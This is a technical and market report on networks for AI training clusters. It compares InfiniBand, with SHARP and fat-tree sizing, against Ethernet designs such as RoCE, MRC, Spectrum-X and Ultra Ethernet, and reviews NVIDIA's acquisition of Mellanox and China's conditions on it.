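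In tests by Graham and colleagues, most of whom worked for Mellanox, SHARP ran at up to 190 Gb/s on 200 Gb/s links. It performed medium and large all-reduces two to five times as fast as software on the servers' ordinary processors. Halving the traffic can explain only about a twofold speedup, so much of the remaining gain probably came from no longer doing the additions on those processors.

GPUs are much better at adding, and SHARP's advantage over them was smaller. When the team trained a translation model on eight GPUs, reductions took 28% of the run time with a ring and 20% with SHARP. If the rest of the work took the same time in both cases, SHARP cut the time spent on reductions by about 36% and the whole run by about 10%, which matches the 10% improvement the team measured with one network adapter. With two adapters the improvement was only 3.7%, because the network was already less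 of a bottleneck. Two other AI benchmarks, on 24 and 32 nodes, improved by 18%.

In the 70-billion-parameter example, SHARP would cut the gradient exchange on a 400 Gb/s network from 0.7 to about 0.35 seconds. This would shorten each step by about 7% if communication and calculation did not overlap, but not at all if they overlapped ideally, because the exchange would already finish during the calculations. SHARP would be more useful with 4,096 GPUs and the same batch, where the exchange takes about as long as the backward pass and leaves no spare time to absorb delays.

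SHARP does little for the all-to-all exchanges in mixture-of-experts models, because those send different data to each GPU and there is nothing to add up. Older hardware also limits how many jobs can use SHARP at once. According to NVIDIA, its 200 Gb/s switches can handle only one large reduction at a time, while the 400 Gb/s generation can handle one per port. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) describes the 400 Gb/s version as ready for production and already running in many training clusters.

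NVIDIA advertises "9x higher performance" for the current version, SHARPv4, and up to 2.5 times the performance in NCCL, its software library for collective operations. Its product page does not give the baselines, so these claims are hard to compare with the earlier measurements. NVIDIA's claim that its InfiniBand range is the only interconnect platform that computes inside the network seems too strong. *From the NYU Ultracomputer to Modern Exascale* (2026) notes that switches in Slingshot, a rival network from Hewlett Packard Enterprise, also contain arithmetic hardware, although this hardware serves operations more typical of scientific computing.

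### Generations and current products

Each generation of InfiniBand has a three-letter name ending in DR, for "data rate". The table gives the nominal speed in one direction.

| Generation | Year introduced | Per lane | Per four-lane port |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SDR | 2001 | 2.5 Gb/s | 10 Gb/s |
| DDR | 2005 | 5 Gb/s | 20 Gb/s |
| QDR | 2007 | 10 Gb/s | 40 Gb/s |
| FDR | 2011 | 14 Gb/s | 56 Gb/s |
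| EDR | 2014 | 25 Gb/s | 100 Gb/s |
| HDR | 2018 | 50 Gb/s | 200 Gb/s |
| NDR | 2022 | 100 Gb/s | 400 Gb/s |
| XDR | 2024 | 200 Gb/s | 800 Gb/s |

The first three generations used a fifth of their bits for encoding, so an SDR port carried only 8 Gb/s of usable data. Later generations lose much less to encoding.

The InfiniBand Trade Association (2023) published the initial XDR specifications in October 2023. Release 2.0 of the standard followed in July 2025 and covers cables and connections at 200 Gb/s per lane, according to the association's *What's new* (2025). The next planned generation, GDR, would double the port speed again, to 1,600 Gb/s.

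NVIDIA's current range for large new clusters is Quantum-X800, which uses XDR. The main switches, the Q3400-RA and Q3401-RD, each have 144 ports at 800 Gb/s and differ mainly in their power supply. The smaller Q3200-RA contains two separate 36-port switches and can link new clusters to older equipment. The matching server adapter is the ConnectX-8. In early 2026, 800 Gb/s switches for NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra GPUs helped InfiniBand sales more than triple in a quarter, according to Communications Today's *AI network ethernet switch sales more than double in Q1 2026*.

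The Q3450-LD also has 144 ports, but it converts electrical signals into light for the fibres right beside the switch chip, an arrangement known as co-packaged optics. Most switches do this conversion in plug-in modules called transceivers. In the Q3450-LD, the electrical signal travels only a few millimetres and, by NVIDIA's figures, loses about 4 decibels instead of 22. NVIDIA advertises this 18-decibel difference, expressed as a ratio, as "63× better signal integrity". The company also claims five times better power efficiency than with ordinary transceivers.

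NVIDIA still sells the previous generation, Quantum-2, for clusters with Hopper GPUs and for buyers who want to spend less. Its QM9700 switch has 64 ports at 400 Gb/s, which operators can split into 128 ports at 200 Gb/s. Equipment from different generations can share a network, with each link running at a speed that both ends support.

### How many GPUs a fat tree can connect

Large InfiniBand networks commonly use a layout called a fat tree. Leaf switches connect directly to the GPUs' adapters, and spine switches sit above them. Each leaf uses half its ports for GPUs and the other half for spines, so it has as much bandwidth to the spines as to its GPUs. In principle, all the GPUs can then send at full speed at once.

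Suppose every switch has k ports and every GPU has one adapter. A leaf connects k/2 GPUs and has one cable to each of k/2 spines. A spine has k ports, so it can connect k leaves. The largest network with two levels therefore has:

- k × k/2 = k²/2 GPUs
- k + k/2 = 3k/2 switches

With 64-port switches, that is 2,048 GPUs and 96 switches.

A bigger network needs a third level. Builders group k/2 leaves and k/2 middle switches into a pod, which connects k²/4 GPUs. With 64-port switches, a pod has 32 leaves, 32 middle switches and 1,024 GPUs. The top level can join k pods using k²/4 more switches, so the whole network has:

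- k × k²/4 = k³/4 GPUs
- k² + k²/4 = 5k²/4 switches

| Ports per switch | Levels | GPUs | Switches | GPUs per switch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64 | 2 | 2,048 | 96 | 21 |
| 64 | 3 | 65,536 | 5,120 | 13 |
| 144 | 2 | 10,368 | 216 | 48 |
| 144 | 3 | 746,496 | 25,920 | 29 |

NVIDIA's manual gives the same figure of 10,368 adapters for a two-level network of its 144-port switches. Connecting that many GPUs with 64-port switches would take three levels and about 810 switches, nearly four times as many as the two-level network needs. It would also take three cables per GPU instead of two, and a packet might have to cross five switches instead of three.

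The number of ports on a switch therefore matters as well as their speed. The trade association made the same point when it added support for 256-port switches to the standard, in an announcement carried by HPCwire (2022). One such switch can replace a fat tree of twelve 64-port switches (eight leaves and four spines). Release 2.0 of the standard allows switches with up to about 64,000 ports, far more than any in NVIDIA's current range.

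A 90-day run of 10^26 operations takes about 32,000 H100s, which would need three levels of 64-port switches, or about 2,500 switches. At the GB200 rate, the same run takes 12,000 GPUs, slightly more than two levels of 144-port switches can connect. For a run a tenth of that size, two levels of 64-port switches can connect enough GPUs at the GB200 rate, or enough H100s if the builder accepts a somewhat longer run.

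A fat tree is called rail-optimised if each leaf connects only GPUs that have the same position in their nodes. With 64-port switches, a leaf connects one GPU from each of 32 nodes. This layout suits a job that uses tensor parallelism within each node, because each GPU then exchanges gradients only with GPUs in the same position in other nodes. In the 1,024-GPU example, each ring of 128 GPUs spans four leaves. If the software orders the ring well, 124 of its 128 connections link GPUs on the same leaf, so the spines carry very little of the traffic.

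### What share of the cost goes to the network

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the network between servers accounted for 17% of hardware and energy costs for training leading models up to 2023. For four models, the paper also counted staff and experiments, which reduced the network's share to 9–13%. These figures assume that the network adds 23% to the cost of the servers. Bonato and colleagues put the share at roughly 20%, but they cite this study, so theirs is not a separate estimate.

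More recently, the investment research firm Bernstein estimated that networking accounts for about 13% of the cost of building an AI data centre, and switches alone for about 3%, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*. The total includes the building and its power supply, which lowers the network's share, but the 13% covers all networking equipment, and InfiniBand or its equivalent is only part of that. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the initial cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion, so 13% would be about $5 billion.

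The fabric probably accounts for 10–20% of a cluster's cost, so a cheaper network can easily lose more money than it saves if it slows training. If the fabric is 15% of the cost, halving its price saves 7.5% of the total, but the saving disappears if training takes just over 8% longer.

Faster links also eventually stop being worth their price. Bonato and colleagues modelled a 70-billion-parameter Llama model training on 128 GPUs and combined the results with estimated network prices. Going from 100 to 200 Gb/s per link roughly halved the time per training step, while going from 800 to 1,600 Gb/s nearly doubled the network's cost and saved little time. They kept GPU speed fixed, and faster GPUs would probably justify a faster network.

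## How InfiniBand compares with Ethernet

InfiniBand has some advantages over Ethernet for training, but large clusters apparently don't need them. When Meta built a large cluster of each kind in 2024, it got equivalent performance from both. OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta now train on Ethernet clusters with tens of thousands of GPUs or more. Ordinary Ethernet was poorly suited to training traffic, though, and engineers spent years adapting it.

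### Why ordinary Ethernet struggled

When a conventional Ethernet switch drops packets, the computers at either end detect the loss and resend them. This works well for web pages, because a short delay in loading one page doesn't affect other users. But in AI training, thousands of GPUs may have to wait for the slowest transfer.

Dropped packets are especially disruptive for RDMA. When one is lost, many RDMA adapters resend it and everything they sent after it, a method called go-back-N. On a 400 Gb/s link with a round trip of 10 microseconds, about 500 KB of data is in transit, so one lost 4 KB packet can force the adapter to resend more than 100 packets. Losing an acknowledgement can be worse. *RDMA over Ethernet for Distributed AI Training at Meta Scale* (Gangidi, Miao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the sender may then wait several milliseconds before it reacts.

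Ethernet also spread training traffic unevenly. When several equally good routes lead to a destination, an Ethernet switch normally uses equal-cost multi-path routing (ECMP). It hashes each packet's addresses and port numbers into an effectively random number and uses that number to pick the route. Packets from the same transfer, or flow, share these values, so they all take the same route and arrive in order. The load evens out across many thousands of small flows, but training produces a few very large ones. In Meta's production jobs, each GPU used only about four queue pairs on average for an all-reduce.

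If eight GPUs each send one flow at full speed and each flow is assigned at random to one of eight links, the chance that every flow gets its own link is 8!/8⁸, or about 0.24%. Otherwise, at least two flows share a link at half speed, which is enough to slow a whole ring all-reduce. More flows help, but when Gangidi and colleagues simulated 1,000 flows on 16 links, the busiest link still carried over 1.2 times the average.

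InfiniBand deals with these two problems through credits and adaptive routing, and Ethernet needed equivalents of both.

### RoCE and its congestion control

RoCE puts InfiniBand's transfers, including the queue pairs and memory keys, inside Ethernet packets. The first version worked only within one local Ethernet network. RoCE v2 wraps each transfer in standard internet (UDP/IP) packets, which ordinary data-centre equipment can route between networks, as *The Life of a Token* explains. But RoCE kept InfiniBand's transport almost unchanged, so it also relied on a network that delivers every packet in order.

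Priority flow control (PFC) stops Ethernet switches from dropping RoCE packets. When a switch's buffer for one priority of traffic is nearly full, the switch sends a pause message to the device filling it, which then stops sending traffic of that priority. The message takes time to arrive, so the switch must keep spare buffer space for data already on the cable. Like InfiniBand's credits, PFC can spread congestion from one switch to the next and delay unrelated traffic.

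To make pauses rarer, engineers added congestion marking, which slows senders much as it does on InfiniBand. The usual scheme for deciding how much to slow them is DCQCN.

Meta found DCQCN hard to tune. On its 200 Gb/s networks, strict marking limits kept pauses rare but made an all-reduce among 32 GPUs about 5% slower and some other cases much slower. Looser settings sped up an all-to-all by about 3% but made pauses and similar signs of congestion two to three times worse. When Meta moved to 400 Gb/s, it also ran into bugs in the adapters' new firmware and turned DCQCN off.

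Meta then limited congestion through its software for collective operations, which lets a GPU send data only after the receiver has signalled that it has buffer space. Gangidi and colleagues tested this by having 16 senders transmit to one receiver at once. With a simple traffic generator, pauses spread back to the senders and stopped them about 10% of the time. With the collective software, the network sent no pauses. Meta ran its 400 Gb/s clusters this way for over a year and reported stable performance.

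Meta took longer to solve the problem of spreading traffic across the network. It first assigned fixed routes, but training slowed, sometimes by 30% or more, when a job occupied only part of a rack. Doubling the capacity above each rack switch helped but was expensive. Meta later divided each transfer among several queue pairs and changed the routing hash so that their traffic took different routes, which improved all-reduce performance by up to 40%.

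### Packet spraying

Packet spraying sends each packet of a transfer by a different route, so a large flow no longer depends on one link. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow et al., 2026) describes MRC, a packet-spraying extension of RoCE that OpenAI and Microsoft developed with AMD, Broadcom and NVIDIA.

An MRC adapter typically rotates through 128 to 256 routes for each queue pair. Packets arrive out of order, but each one carries its own memory address, so the receiving adapter can write it to the right place immediately. If a switch marks a packet to signal congestion, the sender avoids that route for a while. If a packet is lost, the receiver reports which packets arrived, and the sender resends only the missing one and stops using that route until test packets get through.

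MRC doesn't need PFC because it recovers from packet loss quickly. A congested switch can drop packets, or it can remove a packet's data and forward only the header, which lets the receiver detect the loss immediately.

Spraying also makes it practical to divide the network into several parallel networks, or planes. Today's 51.2 terabit-per-second Ethernet switches can each have 64 ports at 800 Gb/s or 512 ports at 100 Gb/s. Three levels of 64-port switches connect at most 65,536 GPUs. If each GPU's 800 Gb/s adapter instead has eight 100 Gb/s connections, one to each of eight planes, two levels of 512-port switches can connect 512²/2, or 131,072, GPUs. Araujo and colleagues calculate that this two-level design needs two thirds as many optical parts and three fifths as many switches as a three-level network.

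InfiniBand networks can also have multiple planes. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) describes one with eight planes, one for each GPU in a node. With two levels of 64-port switches, the design could connect 16,384 GPUs, eight times as many as a single plane could. Each GPU's adapter connected to only one plane, so data sometimes had to pass through another GPU's adapter to change planes.

MRC's developers compared it with ordinary RoCE on 64 GPUs with 400 Gb/s adapters. In a ring all-reduce with large messages, RoCE generally reached only half the possible speed with one queue pair per transfer. RoCE was faster with 16 queue pairs, but still slower than MRC with one. For small messages, they performed about the same. When the team deliberately dropped 1% of packets, RoCE became practically unusable and MRC fell to about a third of its intended speed.

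In another test, seven servers sent data to one server to see whether the congestion would slow an unrelated transfer to an idle server in the same rack. The unrelated transfer slowed by about 25% under RoCE with PFC and DCQCN when each transfer used one queue pair, but it didn't slow at all under MRC.

Meta has designed its own replacement for RoCE, called MetaRoCE, which also sprays packets and doesn't use PFC. Meta (2026) reports that in tests on 64 nodes with AMD GPUs, MetaRoCE was faster than RoCE v2 and kept about 86% of full throughput with 1% packet loss. MRC was tested differently, so these results don't show that MetaRoCE handles losses better than MRC. Neither test included InfiniBand.

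### NVIDIA's Spectrum-X

NVIDIA sells Ethernet equipment for AI as well as InfiniBand. Its Ethernet system, Spectrum-X, combines NVIDIA's Spectrum switches and ConnectX adapters. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (Khashab, Gran Alcoz and colleagues, 2026) explains that the adapter chooses a plane for each packet, and the switches choose a route within that plane based on how busy their ports are. A switch can react in a few hundred nanoseconds, long before a message could reach the sender and return.

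Spectrum-X keeps PFC and controls congestion separately on each plane. Khashab and colleagues, most of whom work only for NVIDIA, argue that spraying packets evenly without tracking congestion on each plane limits a transfer to the speed of its slowest plane. Araujo and colleagues accept that MRC could have this problem if one plane lost enough links, but they say it hasn't happened in production. They also turned off the switches' dynamic routing because it interfered with MRC's path selection. NVIDIA engineers worked on both systems, so the company is evidently prepared to support either approach.

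NVIDIA reports that Spectrum-X reaches 98% of its theoretical line rate, with 99% of messages taking no more than 8–9 microseconds. When 10% of the links inside the network fail, latency rises by 7%. NVIDIA's results come from test systems of about 1,000 GPUs and simulations of up to 256,000 endpoints.

*Nvidia pushes Spectrum-6 Ethernet into gigascale AI factories* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that NVIDIA launched a faster switch, Spectrum-6, in July 2026. It can carry 102.4 terabits per second, enough for 128 ports at 800 Gb/s. *AI基础设施军备竞赛加速* (张) reports that NVIDIA claims Spectrum-X offers up to 1.6 times the AI network performance of generic Ethernet and stays 95% efficient with more than 100,000 GPUs. The 1.6 figure is plausible if "generic Ethernet" means untuned RoCE, since MRC's developers found an even larger gap on 64 GPUs. But it only compares Spectrum-X with other Ethernet, so it doesn't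 show how Spectrum-X performs against InfiniBand.

### Ultra Ethernet and other designs

AMD, Broadcom, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), Intel and Microsoft began work in 2022 on a more thorough replacement for RoCE. Their group became the Ultra Ethernet Consortium, which had more than 100 member companies by the end of 2024 and published version 1.0 of its standard in June 2025.

Hoefler, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations*, argue that InfiniBand's transport reflects the hardware of the 1990s. Adapters then had little computing power, so InfiniBand relied on the network to deliver packets in order. They estimate that adapters can now do over 1,000 times as much computation for every bit moved, which makes it practical for them to handle reordering and losses. The argument is convincing, though its authors wrote the Ultra Ethernet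 standard and many of them work for NVIDIA's competitors.

Ultra Ethernet sprays packets across multiple paths and can run on a network that drops them. Its switches need only ECMP and congestion marking, which data-centre switches already offer. The standard also has an optional credit system much like InfiniBand's. A sender can transmit without first setting up a connection, so adapters in very large clusters have less information to store.

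Version 1.0 of the Ultra Ethernet specification had no equivalent of SHARP, which lets InfiniBand switches add up gradients. *Ultra Ethernet 1.1 extends the specification to scale-up networks* (Kerner, 2026) reports that version 1.1, released on 12 October 2026, adds similar operations. Buyers will still need switches that support them.

| Design | When a switch's buffer fills | How packets are spread |
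| --- | --- | --- |
| InfiniBand | The sender runs out of credits and waits | Switches choose less busy ports |
| Ordinary RoCE | PFC pauses the sender | A hash gives each flow one route |
| Spectrum-X | PFC pauses the sender | Adapters choose planes and switches choose ports |
| MRC | The switch drops or trims packets | Adapters choose a route for each packet |
| Ultra Ethernet | The switch may drop packets; credits are optional | Adapters vary the route for each packet |

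Some companies use neither InfiniBand nor RoCE. Google connects its TPUs with its own Inter-Chip Interconnect, and Amazon uses its Elastic Fabric Adapter, as *Large-Scale AI in Telecom* (2025) notes. HPE sells Slingshot, an Ethernet-based network that *On the Impact of Intra-node Communication* (2025) lists alongside InfiniBand as a network for supercomputers. DeepSeek's engineers cite Slingshot as evidence that an Ethernet design can match InfiniBand's latency.

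### Meta's two clusters

Meta's InfiniBand research clusters had reached 16,000 GPUs, but they were poorly integrated with the rest of its systems. It had four years' experience with RoCE, but only in clusters of up to 4,000 GPUs. It therefore built two clusters of 24,576 H100s, one with each network (Meta, 2024).

Meta trained Llama 3 models on two clusters. One used RoCE with switches from Arista and Meta's own designs, and the other used NVIDIA's Quantum-2 InfiniBand. Both had 400 Gb/s connections, according to Meta (2024). Meta trained the largest model on the RoCE cluster. It reported that, after tuning, the two clusters had "equivalent performance" for large generative AI jobs.

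This is good evidence because Meta bought both networks and used the same GPUs and link speeds in each. But it was not a controlled experiment, because Meta designed the InfiniBand cluster for full bandwidth between all its GPUs and the RoCE cluster to be built quickly, with much less capacity between its zones. Meta then adapted its software to keep most traffic within a zone. The result suggests that good software can make up for lower network capacity, but Meta published no step times, so the performance it called "equivalent" could have differed by a few per cent.

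Before tuning, Meta's large clusters used anywhere from 10% to 90% of their potential bandwidth in an all-gather test, and afterwards they used more than 90%. Meta gives a single range for its large clusters, so these figures don't show whether InfiniBand needed less tuning than Ethernet.

### How much InfiniBand's lower latency matters

DeepSeek's engineers measured how long a 64-byte message took to travel between two machines:

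| Network | Same leaf switch | Different leaf switches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| InfiniBand | 2.8 microseconds | 3.7 microseconds |
| RoCE | 3.6 microseconds | 5.6 microseconds |

In DeepSeek's test, InfiniBand delivered tiny messages between processors 0.8 to 1.9 microseconds faster than Ethernet. DeepSeek trained on InfiniBand but sells neither kind of equipment, so it had little reason to favour either. The test doesn't show how either network behaves under heavy traffic.

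The difference is trivial for the gradient exchange in the 70-billion-parameter example. A ring of 128 GPUs needs 254 rounds, so an extra 1.9 microseconds per round adds about half a millisecond to an exchange that takes 0.7 seconds. With 12,500 copies of the model, it adds at most 0.05 seconds, or about 1% of a four-second step. Overlapping the exchange with calculation could hide some of that delay.

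Mixture-of-experts models are more sensitive to latency because they exchange smaller messages. In DeepSeek's example, which comes from running a model rather than training it, one exchange should ideally take about 120 microseconds, so an extra 1.9 microseconds would make it 1.6% longer. Avoiding that delay is worthwhile, but the losses from badly spread traffic are much larger.

Newer Ethernet equipment may have narrowed the gap, but the available figures are not enough to tell. Araujo and colleagues measured 5.1 microseconds for MRC through one leaf switch and 6.5 between leaves. Their method and hardware differed from DeepSeek's, so the results are not comparable.

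### The largest Ethernet clusters

OpenAI has used MRC in training jobs with 50,000 and 75,000 GPUs. In a test on 42,000 GPUs, large transfers between neighbouring nodes reached 92 GB/s per adapter, out of a theoretical maximum of 100. During the 50,000-GPU job, a faulty optical module repeatedly cut four links. Training slowed by about 25% for a minute and then recovered without a restart. In the 75,000-GPU job, operators rebooted a failed upper-level switch and saw no effect on training speed.

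These results come from people who helped design MRC, and several work for companies that sell the equipment. But OpenAI and Microsoft depend on these networks for their most expensive training runs, and that choice is stronger evidence than a vendor's benchmark.

By 2024, Meta had chosen RoCE for most of its AI capacity (Meta, 2024). By August 2026, it was describing clusters of hundreds of thousands of GPUs spread over several data centres and regions. NVIDIA says that Spectrum-X connects a total of over 1 million GPUs across tens of customers' clusters. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is among the first buyers of Spectrum-6 and is close to having 1.44 million GPUs in operation, according to Morales (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*. That figure is the company's total, so some of those GPUs may use other networks.

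Builders still choose InfiniBand for large clusters. In November 2026 the cloud company Lambda announced a cluster of more than 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs that uses NVIDIA's switches with co-packaged optics (Rojas, 2026, *Lambda connects 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs with NVIDIA photonics switches*). Each switch has 144 ports, like NVIDIA's Q3450-LD InfiniBand switch, so the network is probably InfiniBand.

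### Choosing between them

InfiniBand's main attraction is probably that it works well with less effort. Its credit-based flow control, adaptive routing and central management are parts of one established system that a buyer can get from one supplier. Meta had to develop several routing schemes and its own form of congestion control before RoCE performed well at scale. A company without a large network team might reasonably pay more for InfiniBand to avoid that work.

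InfiniBand also has lower latency and, with SHARP, can reduce the traffic in an all-reduce. *ScaleAcross* (2026) calls InfiniBand with SHARP the "performance ceiling" for collective operations in AI. That may be right for an all-reduce, though not for exchanges between experts, and the paper includes no measurements to support it. The measurements from the Leonardo supercomputer showed that InfiniBand is not always predictable, and its congestion control needs careful tuning.

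The main arguments for Ethernet are choice of suppliers and cost. MRC already runs on adapters from NVIDIA, AMD and Broadcom and on switches with NVIDIA or Broadcom chips. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *UEC Launches Spec 1.0 Transforming Ethernet for AI and HPC at Scale* (2025) promises that equipment from different companies will work together at every layer, down to the cables. DeepSeek's engineers describe InfiniBand hardware as "significantly more expensive" than RoCE, although they preferred InfiniBand for its latency. Operators also know Ethernet well, and Meta could reuse much of its existing network design and many of its tools.

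DeepSeek's engineers also noted that Ethernet switches had more ports, typically 128 on a RoCE switch and 64 on an InfiniBand switch. NVIDIA's newer InfiniBand switches have 144 ports at 800 Gb/s, slightly more than the 128 that one Spectrum-6 Ethernet switch can offer at that speed.

The choice depends partly on the workload. Ordinary RoCE does worst when a few large flows collide, as in a ring all-reduce, and the 64-GPU tests show that this can halve its speed. All-to-all exchanges have many more flows, which spread more evenly, but a receiver can be overwhelmed when many GPUs send to it at once. InfiniBand's measured latency advantage applies mainly to small messages. For large jobs on about 24,000 GPUs, Meta found no meaningful difference between InfiniBand and RoCE after tuning. The tests of MRC, MetaRoCE and Spectrum-X don't show whether InfiniBand would do better or worse on 50,000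 GPUs or more.

Ethernet is a workable substitute for InfiniBand, which matters more for export policy than a performance difference of a few per cent. A buyer who could not get InfiniBand could use Ethernet, which is already used to train some of the largest models, provided that suitable switches and adapters were still available.

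## NVIDIA's market position since it bought Mellanox

NVIDIA has very little competition in InfiniBand but a good deal in networks for AI training, because large clusters can also run on Ethernet. This limits the power over buyers that NVIDIA gets from InfiniBand. But NVIDIA also sells Ethernet equipment and, more importantly, the GPUs that either network connects. China's competition regulator worried about that combination when NVIDIA bought Mellanox, and approved the deal only after NVIDIA promised to keep supplying Chinese customers. US export rules have since made that promise hard to keep.

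### From an open standard to one supplier

Any company can build equipment to the InfiniBand standard, and several did in the early 2000s. Mellanox, founded in 1999 and based mainly in Israel, made chips, and start-ups such as Voltaire, Topspin and SilverStorm built switches around them. Few of these companies stayed independent for long. Cisco bought Topspin in 2005 and later left the InfiniBand business. QLogic bought SilverStorm and another InfiniBand company, PathScale, in 2006. Mellanox bought Voltaire in 2011.

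QLogic was Mellanox's main remaining rival with its own InfiniBand chips. Intel bought QLogic's InfiniBand business in 2012 and used the technology to develop Omni-Path, a proprietary network that does not work with InfiniBand equipment. Intel's move to Omni-Path therefore left Mellanox with one fewer InfiniBand competitor. Omni-Path ran at 100 Gb/s, and Intel dropped its planned 200 Gb/s successor in 2019. Cornelis Networks, a new company, took over the technology in 2020 and released a 400 Gb/s version in 2025.

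The European Commission's *Case M.9424* (2019), its decision on the Mellanox purchase, helps to explain why no other company entered the InfiniBand market. Competitors told the Commission that they would need at least three years to launch a fabric to rival Mellanox's latest, and several mentioned Omni-Path as a warning. New generations of InfiniBand have appeared every two to four years, so a newcomer's product could easily be a generation behind at launch. Customers also bought InfiniBand adapters, switches and cables almost exclusively as complete systems, which made it hard to enter the market with only one good product. With Ethernet, they could buy adapters and switches from different companies.

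### The purchase

Mellanox had revenue of $1.33 billion in 2019 from InfiniBand and Ethernet equipment. In March of that year, NVIDIA agreed to buy it for $125 a share in cash, or $6.9 billion, about five times that revenue. Press reports had named Intel, Microsoft and Xilinx, a maker of programmable chips, as other possible buyers. The deal closed on 27 April 2020, more than 13 months after the agreement, because several competition authorities had to approve it.

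The European Commission put "high performance fabrics", such as InfiniBand and Omni-Path, in a separate market from Ethernet, mainly because of latency. NVIDIA had told the Commission that InfiniBand and Ethernet were substitutes, with no technical differences that would stop a customer from switching. Server makers and most of the end customers who gave a view said they would consider only a high performance fabric for some work, typically demanding scientific computing and AI training. Most customers and competitors also doubted that an Ethernet rival to InfiniBand would emerge within two or three years, although some customers made an exception for Slingshot.

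NVIDIA had an interest in a broad market definition because it made Mellanox look smaller. The Commission was probably right to define the market more narrowly in 2019, and it cleared the purchase without conditions that December. But Meta's InfiniBand and Ethernet clusters performed equally well in 2024, so NVIDIA's argument now fits large-scale training much better than it did then.

### InfiniBand's share and NVIDIA's share

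The most detailed public figures on the two companies' positions at the time come from China's regulator, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR). Akin Gump's *Nvidia/Mellanox* (2020), a law firm's analysis of SAMR's decision, gives these shares:

| Market | Company | Worldwide | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPU accelerators | NVIDIA | 90–95% | 95–100% |
| Dedicated network equipment | Mellanox | 55–60% | 80–85% |
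| High-speed Ethernet adapters | Mellanox | 60–65% | 65–70% |

The category "dedicated network equipment" includes InfiniBand and presumably its proprietary rivals, which would explain why Mellanox's worldwide share was not higher. China depended on Mellanox more than the rest of the world did. The European Commission put Mellanox's share of Ethernet switches at 5% or less. The acquisition therefore gave NVIDIA a commanding position in InfiniBand and adapters, but almost none in the Ethernet switches that now compete with InfiniBand.

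NVIDIA's networking revenue was $8.2 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2025, about six times Mellanox's revenue for all of 2019. Networking made up 16% of NVIDIA's data-centre revenue that quarter. NVIDIA reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the same quarter of 2026. If networking's share stayed the same, networking revenue was about $17 billion.

These totals include NVLink, which Mellanox never sold, and NVIDIA does not normally break them down into NVLink, InfiniBand and Ethernet. It gave a partial breakdown in August 2025, when it said that annualized sales of Spectrum-X, its Ethernet platform, exceeded $10 billion. That is at least $2.5 billion a quarter, or about a third of the $7.3 billion in networking revenue for the latest quarter. InfiniBand made up at most about two thirds, and probably much less, because NVIDIA was also shipping many racks full of NVLink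 switches.

InfiniBand has been losing its early lead in the overall market for AI cluster switches. The research firm Dell'Oro put its share at more than 80% in late 2023, but by mid-2025 judged that Ethernet was well placed to overtake it. In early 2026, InfiniBand sales more than tripled while sales of Ethernet switches for AI networks more than doubled, according to Communications Today. If both figures use the same starting point, InfiniBand regained some market share, though new switches for a single generation of GPUs may explain much of that gain.

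A customer who chooses Ethernet over InfiniBand may still buy from NVIDIA, either by choosing Spectrum-X or by putting NVIDIA adapters in the servers and connecting them to Broadcom-based switches, as MRC allows. InfiniBand's market share is therefore a poor measure of NVIDIA's, which could keep growing even if InfiniBand disappeared. An export rule would miss much of what NVIDIA sells if it covered only InfiniBand, and would miss other companies' Ethernet equipment if it targeted NVIDIA.

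### Does selling GPUs and networks together shut out rivals?

NVIDIA can use its dominance in GPUs to sell its networking equipment. Suppose a cluster costs $100 million, with $85 million for servers full of NVIDIA GPUs and $15 million for the network. If NVIDIA takes 5% off the servers for customers who also buy its network, they save $4.25 million. A rival that sells only networking equipment would have to cut its price by about 28% to match that. NVIDIA could get much the same effect without a discount by delivering scarce GPUs sooner to customers who buy both, or by making its software work best with its own switches.

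Contracts are private, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether NVIDIA does any of this. Zhitong's *NVIDIA is suspected of violating antitrust laws* (2024) reports that antitrust officials were concerned that NVIDIA may restrict customers from turning to other suppliers, and that the US Department of Justice had also sought to investigate the company. These are only suspicions, and they mostly concern GPUs rather than networks.

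NVIDIA builds its ConnectX-8 adapters into the main board of its eight-GPU B300 systems, so buyers get NVIDIA adapters even if another company's would have been cheaper. This leaves rival adapter makers little opportunity to supply these systems. Rival switch makers can still compete, because the adapters can run Ethernet as well as InfiniBand.

Other switch makers have sold to NVIDIA's biggest customers. Arista supplied switches for Meta's RoCE cluster, and the MRC networks of OpenAI and Microsoft can use equipment from several companies. NVIDIA has therefore not shut rivals out of scale-out networks for the largest buyers, which have large engineering teams and order enough GPUs to bargain. A smaller company that wants a working cluster quickly has neither advantage and is more likely to buy everything from NVIDIA. That could be because NVIDIA pressures it or because one system from one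 supplier is less trouble.

The case against NVIDIA is stronger for scale-up networks. Its GPUs exchange data at full speed only over NVLink, and nobody sells an independent alternative for them. NVIDIA has begun to open this system to partners. Marvell (2026) announced in March that it would supply custom AI chips and scale-up networking compatible with NVLink, and that NVIDIA had invested $2 billion in the company. Customers gain a choice of chips, but NVIDIA still supplies the supporting technology and decides who may join, so such partners are unlikely to put much pressure on its prices.

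### China's conditions

China's State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) could review NVIDIA's purchase of Mellanox because Mellanox sold equipment in China. The companies filed for approval in April 2019, withdrew and refiled in February 2020, and received a decision on 16 April 2020. SAMR feared that the combined company would use its strength in GPUs and networking to tie the products together, control prices and keep competitors out. The usual objection, that a merger removes a competitor, did not apply because the two companies did not compete with each other.

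SAMR attached seven conditions and published five of them. Akin Gump describes what they require, and Ni, in *涉嫌违反中国反垄断法,英伟达被立案调查*, a Global Times report, lists the terms on tying in more detail:

- **Tying:** NVIDIA must not force customers in China to buy its GPUs and Mellanox's equipment together, or hinder them from buying or using either one alone. Customers who buy one alone must not get worse service, prices or software functions.
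- **Supply:** NVIDIA must keep supplying both products on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Customers, distributors and server makers must have the chance to stockpile them for up to one year.
- **Compatibility:** The products must continue to work with other suppliers' equipment. Zhitong mentions a related duty to give competitors information within 90 days of offering new products.
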